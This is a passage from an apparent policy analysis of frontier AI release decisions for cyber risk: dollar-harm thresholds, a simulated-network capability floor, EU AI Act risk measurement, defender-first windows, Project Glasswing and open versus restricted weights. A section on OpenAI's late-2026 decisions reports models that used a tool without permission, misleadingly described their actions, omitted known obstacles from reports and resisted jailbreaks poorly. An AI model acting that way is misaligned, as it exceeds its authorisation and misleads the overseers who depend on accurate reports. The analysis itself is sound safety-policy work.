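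The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders. If defenders' AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from the two least skilled tiers, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The calculation also counts only extra attempts, although existing criminals would presumably use the model too. Anterola and colleagues assume that half of the 50,000 break-in attempts at large firms succeed without AI. If those attackers also succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm on that pathway would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

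Public access exceeds the $1 billion limit despite these uncertainties. The estimated total would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to fall below the limit, and even with the lowest baseline, public access adds $13.6 billion. Trusted access is estimated to fall within the limit, but it would exceed it if the scalars were a little more than three times too low. Only measurements of how well vetting and monitoring work can settle whether trusted access is within the limit.

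A limit of $1 billion would also rule out far weaker models. By the same method, public access to a model that never succeeds against large firms adds $49.9 billion, almost three-quarters of the total for Mythos Preview. The calculation therefore gives little reason to set the cutoff at Mythos Preview. It also measures harm against a world without AI. If the public already had a model like OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which adds an estimated $55.9 billion, the marginal risk of Mythos Preview would be $12 billion, and the allowable exposure would rise from 1.5% to about 8%.

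### An annual total and a single disaster

The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require developers to address catastrophic risks, defined as risks of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 applies these figures to a single incident, whereas Anterola and colleagues add up the damage from a year of incidents. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the $1 billion only as a rough reference. The measures of damage also differ, since SB 53 counts property damage and the $500 billion baseline includes spending on defence.

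A large yearly total can consist of incidents that are each far too small to meet the legal definition. The $12 billion for break-ins at large firms comes from 3,000 incidents costing $4 million each. Only two of the ten pathways average more than $1 billion in losses per success: sabotage of critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and national-scale attacks ($10 billion). Under the paper's inputs, AI adds 0.0026 successes a year on these two pathways, or about one every 380 years. It also adds about one successful attack through suppliers every three years. These attacks average $500 million in losses, and some could exceed $1 billion.

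A legislator worried about disasters would concentrate on these three pathways. They contribute less than 0.3% of the $67.9 billion annual total, so an error in estimating them would hardly affect that total, but it could completely change the estimated chance of a disaster. A developer needs to estimate both the annual total and the chance of a disaster, and probably needs a separate limit for each.

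### A floor based on a simulated intrusion

Anterola and colleagues also propose a minimum capability threshold that does not depend on the dollar estimates. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network at a rate distinguishable from zero, using at most 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes).

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
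|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts. The simulation tests a whole attack instead of isolated puzzles, though its success rate is not a direct estimate of success against real companies. A release limit based on this test has to specify the token budget, because raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by as much as 59%. The improvement showed no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

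Anterola and colleagues chose the boundary between zero and non-zero because it is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run cannot decide the result. But under Clopper–Pearson, the standard method they specify, the lower end is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once, so a lucky run would still decide it. The result also depends on the number of runs, since a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 99% chance in a hundred. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would be more robust. On the results above, Mythos Preview would meet that threshold but GPT-5.5 would not.

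The proposed shared floor would at least have applied equally to both models. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview did better on the simulated network, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so any limits on its release were at the company's discretion. No authority could yet enforce such a floor. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but not for missing an industry-wide standard.

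The floor is the lowest of several proposed levels. A higher level would apply when a model can find unknown flaws by itself, and another when it can carry out an entire break-in against a well-defended target. AI systems have already reached the first of these higher levels for open-source software, where one set of automated agents found 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

### Biology and automated research

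Anterola and colleagues could not set a floor for biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and again multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. Advice alone can't do much if the physical stages remain hard. If novices already succeed at planning half the time, perfect planning advice can at most double their overall chance of success. The proposed rule would therefore require evidence that AI helps with acquiring, formulating and delivering an agent. It might apply if at least a tenth of simulations showed AI doubling the overall chance of success, with most of the gain at those three stages. Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates needed for such a simulation.

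Automated AI research has no particular victim or method of attack, so there the proposed threshold concerns the speed of progress. A model would cross it if AI made progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. This matches OpenAI's wording, if "several months" means three, and it yields the same extra progress as Anthropic's:

(5 − 1) × ¼ year = (2 − 1) × 1 year = one extra year of progress

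Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, the score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, well below the rule's threshold of five times. The rule can only detect an acceleration that has already happened, and it doesn't distinguish acceleration caused by AI from acceleration caused by the company buying more computers. A company could also stay below the threshold by delaying a release, unless auditors see the model earlier.

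### What the EU AI Act counts as risk

The EU AI Act also makes obligations depend on risk. It bans some uses of AI and imposes requirements on high-risk systems, but not on most others. Like Koessler and colleagues, the Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but the EU has published no method for calculating it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the calculated risk depends heavily on which event one counts.

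Suppose one in a million conversations with a chatbot seriously harms the user, and the chatbot has ten million conversations a year. The probability of harm is 0.0001% for a single conversation, but the probability of at least one harmful conversation during the year is more than 99.99%. Both figures describe the same level of danger, an expected ten harmful conversations a year. Stating harm as a yearly total, as Anterola and colleagues do, removes the ambiguity about which event a probability refers to.

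The EU AI Act doesn't settle how to combine probability with severity. Take one system with a one in 10,000 chance of causing €1 billion of harm and another with an even chance of causing €400,000. Their expected harms are €100,000 and €200,000, so the second is worse by that measure. But a regulator who first considers only systems that could cause at least €100 million of harm would never examine it. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act leans towards this severity-first approach, because it bans certain uses however unlikely the harm. They also read it as weighing harm against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation. For example, the Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. Some harms also have no natural price. The European Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights, although courts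 award damages for some violations. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by severity instead.

Companies can take advantage of these ambiguities. A provider that observes 1,000 conversations and sees no harm might report a probability of zero. But that record is statistically compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 harmful conversations a year in the chatbot example. The less data the provider collects, the easier it is to report zero. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". It matters because the Act lets providers argue that their own system poses no significant risk, even though it is used in a listed high-risk area. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. Their analysis covers AI systems with particular uses rather than general-purpose models, but a developer estimating the risk of a model release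 must also choose whether to count requests, users or years.

### OpenAI's decisions in late 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyber attacks. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). Although Critical is the highest threshold, OpenAI began releasing the model that month with stronger safeguards. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

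In November, OpenAI offered approved users a version built for security work. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, organisations must prove their identity, accept limits on how they use the model and work on managed devices, while individual researchers need an invitation, identity checks and a physical security key. These measures should reduce both the access and the leakage in the exposure formula. Calculating the reductions would require data on how often impostors pass the checks and how often someone takes over an approved account.

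OpenAI, by contrast, cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She also criticised how it reported its work to users. OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to persist through obstacles. In tests it tried to use a tool or service without permission, and it was more likely to give a misleading account of its actions, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). OpenAI may still train later models from the same base.

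OpenAI released a model that had crossed its highest cyber threshold and withheld the next one because of how it behaved. A capability threshold would not have caught that behavior. A risk threshold could in principle cover it, because a model that exceeds its authority can cause harm without a malicious user. To estimate that risk, an analyst would need to know how many tasks the model performs, how often it exceeds its authority, and how much damage it does each time.

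OpenAI's next release shows why outsiders would want such numbers. GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the Critical level for cyber attacks, became available to paying ChatGPT users in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions in response and acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security research.

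The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may be much milder in the new models, but judging whether OpenAI applied the same standard would require a numerical limit and comparable scores for all three. OpenAI also found that the new models initially resisted jailbreaks less well, and it adjusted what they refuse. This release most closely matches public access with safety filters in the scheme of Anterola and colleagues, who assume an exposure of 45% to 60% for that kind of access. To meet the scheme's 1.5% target, OpenAI's restrictions would have to prevent more than 98% of the harm that unrestricted public access would cause.

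## Giving defenders access first

The release limits described so far restrict who can use a model or what they can do with it. A developer can also control the order in which people get it. If it uses a defender-first window, it has to decide how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. Software companies faced a similar question long before AI when they had to decide how long to keep a reported security flaw secret.

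### Why a disclosure deadline helps

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its vendor privately first. Publishing the flaw immediately would inform attackers before a patch (a repair) exists, but never publishing it would give the vendor little reason to hurry, because customers bear most of the losses if an attacker finds the same flaw. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a planner who acts for the public and sets a protected period before publication. The vendor, knowing the deadline, decides when to patch. In the model, the best protected period is longer than zero but finite.

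In an invented example, a vendor can patch a flaw in 30 days for $500,000, in 90 days for $200,000 or in 180 days for $100,000. While the flaw is secret, attackers who discover it themselves cost users $2,000 a day. Once it is public, users lose $20,000 a day until it is patched. The vendor bears a fifth of these losses and picks the patch date with the lowest total cost to itself.

| Deadline for publication | Vendor patches on | Users' losses | Losses plus cost of the patch |
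|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Day 90 | $1,800,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 30 days | Day 90 | $1,260,000 | $1,460,000 |
| 90 days | Day 90 | $180,000 | $380,000 |
| Never | Day 180 | $360,000 | $460,000 |

The 90-day deadline works because it raises the vendor's cost of waiting until day 180 from $172,000 to $496,000. The 30-day deadline fails because a rushed patch costs the vendor more than its share of the extra losses, so the vendor misses the deadline and users suffer losses as a result.

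A disclosure deadline of 90 days, sometimes with 30 more, became the industry's norm. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that it protects users under three conditions. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the vendor must patch it before attackers find it, and users must have time to install the patch before attackers use it to work out how to exploit the flaw. AI makes all three conditions less likely to hold, because it lets many people find the same flaw cheaply and cuts the time between a patch and a working attack from days or weeks to hours.

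In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Canann (2019) showed that releasing an update, which also reveals the flaw, can be the best policy only when attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. If searching takes a lot of effort, keeping the flaw secret may protect users better. Landolt and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which AI makes searching almost effortless. Attackers will then strike whether or not anyone discloses the flaw, so secrecy no longer gives defenders a head start, though having a better model than the attackers still might.

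### A race between defender and attacker

Landolt and colleagues treat the release as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a decision and the others respond to it. The laboratory moves first and chooses a window of W weeks. The defender gets the new model at once, and the attacker keeps the previous one until the window ends. A window of zero weeks is a public release. Under an embargo, neither side gets the new model during the game's 48 weeks.

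The defender and the attacker then race over one to three flaws, each attempting one step on one flaw per week. The defender must find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch. About 11% of users install the patch each week, so full protection takes nine more weeks. This rate comes from an industry average of 63 days to repair a flaw. The attacker only has to find the flaw and develop an exploit, or can start from the patch once it ships. Once it has a working exploit, the attacker does up to one unit of damage a week, and less as more users install the patch.

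Each step's chance of success depends on the player's AI model. With Mythos Preview, either side has a 31% weekly chance of finding a flaw. The defender has a 31% chance of building a patch and a 37% chance of completing its tests, and the attacker has a 26% chance of developing an exploit.

Backward induction gives the value of this race by starting from the last week and working back. Suppose the attacker can already exploit the only flaw and the defender has built a patch but not tested it. In the last week, the loss is 1 whatever the defender does. With two weeks left, the loss is 2 if the patch is still untested, because it can no longer reach users in time. If the defender has tested it, shipping it now protects 11% of users by the following week, and the loss is 1.89. With three weeks left and an untested patch, the expected loss is therefore

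1 + (0.37 × 1.89) + (0.63 × 2) = 2.96

Repeating this for every possible position, working back to the first week, gives the expected loss for the whole game. When both players have a choice, the calculation assumes that each picks the mix of moves that does best against the other's strongest reply.

The laboratory does this for every window length and picks the one with the highest payoff:

U(W) = u(W) − c × W

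Here u(W) is the defender's welfare, and c is the laboratory's loss from each week of delay. Welfare is negative because it counts only expected damage and a small penalty for each step the defender takes. An embargo counts as 48 weeks of delay.

### What equal access and a head start do

When both sides have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the defender's welfare is −13.79. When both have Mythos Preview, it is only slightly better, at −13.22, and the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place.

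The weekly probabilities help explain the result. A step with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, and adding up the average times for each side's steps gives that side's average total time. These totals are for a single flaw and leave out attacks that start from a patch.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the defender ships a patch | Weeks until the attacker can exploit the flaw |
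|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

In Landolt and colleagues' figures, the defender falls behind the attacker only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. With the two older models, the defender ships a patch first on average, although the patch still needs nine weeks to reach everyone. Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender having more steps to complete, but the attacker pulls ahead with newer models because these models speed up exploit development more than repair. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the weekly chance of developing an exploit rises 6.5-fold and the chance of building a patch 3.4-fold.

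Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone puts the defender ahead of the attacker again, as the last row shows. With two flaws and a delay cost of 0.05 a week, the best window is about 24 weeks. It raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27, the same as when both sides had GPT-4o. The total delay cost is 24 × 0.05 = 1.2, so the laboratory's payoff rises by 2.28. Keeping the attacker on Opus 4.6, apparently for the whole 48 weeks, raises welfare by 3.75, so the second 24 weeks would add only about 0.27 to welfare and another 1.2 to the delay cost.

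Landolt and colleagues also reran the one-flaw version of the game with 150 random variations of the weekly probabilities. A window was the best choice in 95% of the variations for Mythos Preview, and in 80% to 87% for the three earlier releases.

### What the 24 weeks depend on

The game's setup almost guarantees that a window helps the defender. One side's loss is the other's gain, so giving the attacker a worse model for a while can hardly hurt the defender. The calibration adds estimates of how much the window helps and how long it should last, but both depend on numbers nobody has measured.

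The delay cost is the weakest of them. Landolt and colleagues had no public data for it, so they tried a range of values in a simplified version of the game, found those for which the best window is neither zero nor the full period, and chose a value among them. It is therefore unsurprising that an intermediate window comes out best. On the results above, an immediate release would do better than the 24-week window if the delay cost were above 0.145 a week, and a 48-week window would do better if it were below about 0.011.

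A delay cost of 0.05 means that each week of delay costs the laboratory a twentieth of the damage an attacker could do in a week with an unpatched flaw. If the laboratory gives up $50 million in revenue for each week it waits, the 24-week delay is right only if an attacker could do $1 billion of damage a week.

The payoff also counts all of the defender's losses as the laboratory's own. A laboratory that bore only a third of them would gain 1.16 from the 24-week window, less than the 1.2 it costs, and would choose a shorter window or none. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory's private choice can fall short of what is best for society.

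The best window also depends on the number of flaws. For Mythos Preview, it is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. The calculation becomes too large beyond three flaws, but real defenders deal with thousands, and the game can't show whether the best window keeps growing.

The weekly probabilities come from five invented experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, who converted benchmark scores into success rates. The 150 variations reflect only the differences among the five sets of answers, so they can't reveal an error that all five share, which is a serious risk when one language model plays every expert. The model also assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which overstates the strength of the defence, and that the attacker pays nothing to attack, which overstates the harm.

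For a laboratory planning a real window, the most important omission is probably the possibility that the attacker gets an equally good model elsewhere. In the analysis, the attacker can still find flaws with the older model during the window, but the new one never leaks and no rival releases an equivalent. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI developers would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. A 24-week window lasts about five and a half months, close to the short end of that range.

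### The chance of finishing in time

Commey's model does include substitutes. A window works only if the selected defenders have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the model becomes public. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, both per year, and τ the length of the window in years. Commey assumes both rates are constant, so the average waiting times are 1/μ and 1/λ.

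The chance that defenders finish in a short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

P = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

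Commey's baseline values are 2.5 for μ, an average of 146 days to deploy protection, and 0.95 for λ, an average of a little over a year to find a substitute. A window of 168 days is 0.46 years, so

P = 2.5/3.45 × (1 − e^(−3.45 × 0.46)) = 0.725 × 0.796 ≈ 58%

Doubling the window to 48 weeks raises the chance of success to 69%, while doubling deployment speed raises it to 79%. When deployment is slow, a long window helps very little. In one of Commey's cases, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months. A one-year window then succeeds 11% of the time, and an unlimited window would barely change that figure.

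These rates are illustrative, and the assumption that they are constant matters as much as their values. It implies that defenders might finish on the first day, but real repairs take some minimum time. If deployment always took exactly 146 days, the 24-week window would succeed 68% of the time, and any window shorter than 146 days would always fail. The formula also describes a single typical deployment and leaves out faulty patches, defenders who work at different speeds, and leaks from defenders.

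In Commey's wider welfare model, which also counts the other benefits and drawbacks of each form of release, the best window is 1.72 years, almost four times the window in Landolt and colleagues' game. Commey warns against treating the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The company had decided that a general release would be too dangerous because attackers could use the model to find flaws, so it gave selected defenders access instead. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the first partners. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model, according to Quartz (2026).

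Anthropic started with about 50 partners. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners this way lets a few repairs protect many users, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need such tools.

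In the best-known result, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The comparison was not controlled, since Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, and nobody knows how many of the 271 flaws an attacker would have found. But the result does show a defender completing every step from finding flaws to delivering fixes. Mozilla could do this because it owns the code, employs people to repair it and sends updates directly to users.

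Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, was much harder to repair. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these. They found that 90.6% were real flaws and that 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

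Anthropic said the number was low partly because many reports were recent and it had probably missed some repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, though that figure presumably excludes those not yet patched. Finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, which agrees with a sensitivity test by Landolt and colleagues in which the outcome depended most on how fast the defender built and tested patches.

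Later counts differ widely. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings, which VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, analyses in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* report a survey of partners that also covers the partners' own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives the most recent figures.

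| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Flaws found | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers (Anthropic) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| September | All findings in open-source scans (Garrity) | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% |
| October | 33 partners' findings plus Anthropic's own scans (Punto Informatico) | About 135,000 | More than 9,300 | 7% |
| November | All findings in open-source scans (VulnCheck) | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% |
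| Late November | Flaws identified in 680 open-source projects (EconoTimes) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The shares below 1% make the programme look worse than it was, because they count every finding, including many that Anthropic had not yet reported to anyone and that maintainers therefore couldn't fix. Still, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November and recorded only 15 more fixes. The jump from 217 fixes to 629 within a month suggests that the two counts define a fix differently or that Anthropic recorded many fixes at once.

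VulnCheck also questions the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they did not describe vulnerabilities, while Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its findings are real. One project is a small sample, but each rejected report took up a maintainer's time. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of known flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited two of them. The low number could mean that the patches came in time or that attackers had little interest in those flaws.

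The latest count allows a rough estimate of μ for open-source software. If Anthropic had known of the 5,087 flaws for four months on average, which is a guess, and maintainers had patched 12% of them, μ is about 0.4 a year instead of Commey's 2.5. With the same λ, a 24-week window then succeeds 14% of the time instead of 58%. The real chance would be higher if maintainers patch the most dangerous flaws first, but users' delays in installing patches would lower it. μ must be far higher for Firefox than for a volunteer project, so a window long enough for Firefox could be much too short for the volunteer project.

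### After the window

Landolt and colleagues' 24 weeks would have ended on 22 September 2026. Two weeks later, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger programme of vetted access instead of releasing its most capable cyber model without restrictions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating incidents and confirming flaws, and is open to company security teams, open-source maintainers and some individual researchers. Red Team Access is open only to organisations and adds authorised tests that simulate attacks. Specialized Access is for organisations allowed to test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. The existing Glasswing partners received this tier.

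A defender's advantage in this arrangement depends more on vetting and safeguards than on timing. Anthropic tested the safeguards by having its model Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each. Without approved access, safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, safeguards blocked 46 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, safeguards blocked none and 34 succeeded, so Defense Access allowed about an eighth as many successes. These figures don't measure how well the safeguards work against people who disguise their requests or get approval under false pretences. Landolt and colleagues leave safeguards of this kind to future work.

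Commey recommends ending a window when milestones are met, such as tested patches and coverage of important open-source software, instead of on a fixed date. This makes sense because μ varies so much between Firefox and volunteer projects, but a developer can't make its rivals wait for the milestones. The developer would also have to pay for some of the repair work, or a window for volunteer-run software might never end.

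From January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten its deadline for disclosing high- and critical-severity flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes. In the invented example, a 30-day deadline cost far more than a 90-day one because the vendor missed it. Suppose AI helps attackers find secret flaws, so users lose $10,000 a day before publication instead of $2,000. If a rushed patch still costs $500,000, the total is $1.7 million with the 30-day deadline and $1.1 million with the 90-day one. If AI also cuts the cost of a rushed patch to $400,000, the vendor meets the 30-day deadline and the total falls to $700,000. A volunteer who can't work any faster would miss it, leaving users exposed to a publicly known flaw for longer.

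## Comparing restricted access with open weights

When a defender-first window ends, the developer has to choose between restricting the model further and publishing its weights. Commey responds to the usual argument for restriction, that it gains time, by asking whom it delays. A state agency or a rich criminal group might steal the weights or find another way around the restriction, while a volunteer who maintains open-source software has fewer options. If attackers find a replacement sooner than the volunteer does, restriction delays defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

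### Whom restriction delays

Commey's model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries and distributed defenders (the many maintainers and organisations that protect software) look for a substitute when they can't get an AI model. Opportunists misuse a model only if it is easy to obtain.

As in the formula for a defender-first window, adversaries find substitutes at a constant rate λ_S and defenders at a constant rate λ_D. When a group has separate routes to a substitute, their rates add. If theft alone would take four years on average and a rival's release would take two, the combined rate is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 a year, which gives an average wait of 16 months. A substitute only has to be adequate for a particular task, so one model might replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out a whole break-in.

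Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries (an average wait of 1.05 years) and 0.70 for defenders (1.43 years). To add up access over time, Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ. A group that finds a substitute at time T and keeps it has discounted access of

∫ e^(−ρt) dt, from T onwards, = e^(−ρT) / ρ

Because T is random, with density λe^(−λT), the average value of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). Expected access is therefore

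A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Discounted access time under restriction increases with λ, so adversaries get more of it than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries have 2.09 discounted years of access under restriction and defenders have 1.90. Immediate open release would give both groups 1/0.35 = 2.86 discounted years. Restriction reduces adversaries' access by 0.77 discounted years and defenders' by 0.95, a difference of about two months.

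### What a release adds after a year

A decision-maker may care more about who will be better equipped on a certain date. If a release gives a group a capability q immediately, and the group would have found a substitute by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt), the release adds

q × e^(−λt)

For one unit of capability after one year, this gives:

| Group | Rate of finding a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Capability the release adds |
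|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated adversaries here, but adversaries would gain more if the model were at least 28% more useful for attack than for defence. In Commey's baseline it is 16% more useful for attack, which narrows the gap to 0.47 for defenders and 0.43 for adversaries. The ranking also reverses if defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries. With substitution rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, a release adds 0.22 to defenders and 0.82 to adversaries.

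Opportunists could matter more than defenders or sophisticated adversaries. Suppose a unit of capability does as much harm in a sophisticated adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. Release then has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 before counting opportunists. Since opportunists gain nearly a full unit, release does more harm than good if capability is more than about 11% as harmful in their hands as in a sophisticated adversary's.

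### When open release overtakes control

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less harm restriction prevents. Commey derives the rate at which open release becomes the better choice. Let M be the total discounted harm that adversaries would do with the model. Let N be the net advantage of control over open release if adversaries could never find a substitute, and let θ = N/M. The threshold is

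λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

In an invented example, adversaries with the model would do $100 million of harm a year, so M is $100 million / 0.35 = $286 million. N includes everything else that release would change, such as the benefits to users and defenders, opportunistic misuse, and irreversible losses. If N is $200 million, θ is 0.70 and the threshold is 0.82 a year. Commey's rate of 0.95 is above the threshold, so open release is better by about $9 million. But N is very uncertain, and increasing it by 10%, to $220 million, raises the threshold to 1.17 and makes control the better choice.

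There may also be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are severe enough to raise N above $286 million, control is better even if adversaries find a substitute on the first day. If users gain so much from open weights that N is negative, release is better even if adversaries never find one.

The default safeguards on an open model have opposing effects on N. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, but that the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. At baseline, they prevent 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38 units of misuse a year and reduce defensive capability by 0.13 × 1.5 = 0.20 units. If each unit of defence prevents one unit of harm, the safeguards are worth keeping, counting only these two effects. If they made defenders 30% less effective, the loss of defensive capability would be 0.45 units and they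 would do more harm than good.

### Where each policy wins

In a fuller version of the model, harm grows more than in proportion to attackers' lead over defenders. Commey compares the welfare under four policies at the baseline values, in arbitrary units.

| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with default safeguards | −1.067 |
| Immediate open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 |
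| Controlled access | −1.459 |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

These scores include a one-time penalty of 0.38 for the irreversibility of open release with safeguards, which nobody has measured. Without the penalty, immediate release would score −0.73, higher than the same window at −0.86. If the penalty were above 0.73, controlled access would score higher than immediate release.

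The list also leaves out an important option, in which the developer gives the window's selected defenders permanent access and never publishes the weights. Using Commey's equations and baseline values, and counting the delay cost as a discounted yearly amount, this option scores −0.95, better than all four policies. A one-time loss of more than 0.16, perhaps from a break-in at the developer, would put it behind immediate release with safeguards. Anthropic's vetted access for defenders resembles this option more than it resembles Commey's controlled access, under which even admitted defenders gain nothing until they find a substitute. The low score for controlled access is therefore weak evidence against programmes like Anthropic's.

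Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs, spread evenly over each input's chosen range, and repeated this with wider ranges.

| Policy | Share of wins, reference ranges | Share of wins, wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
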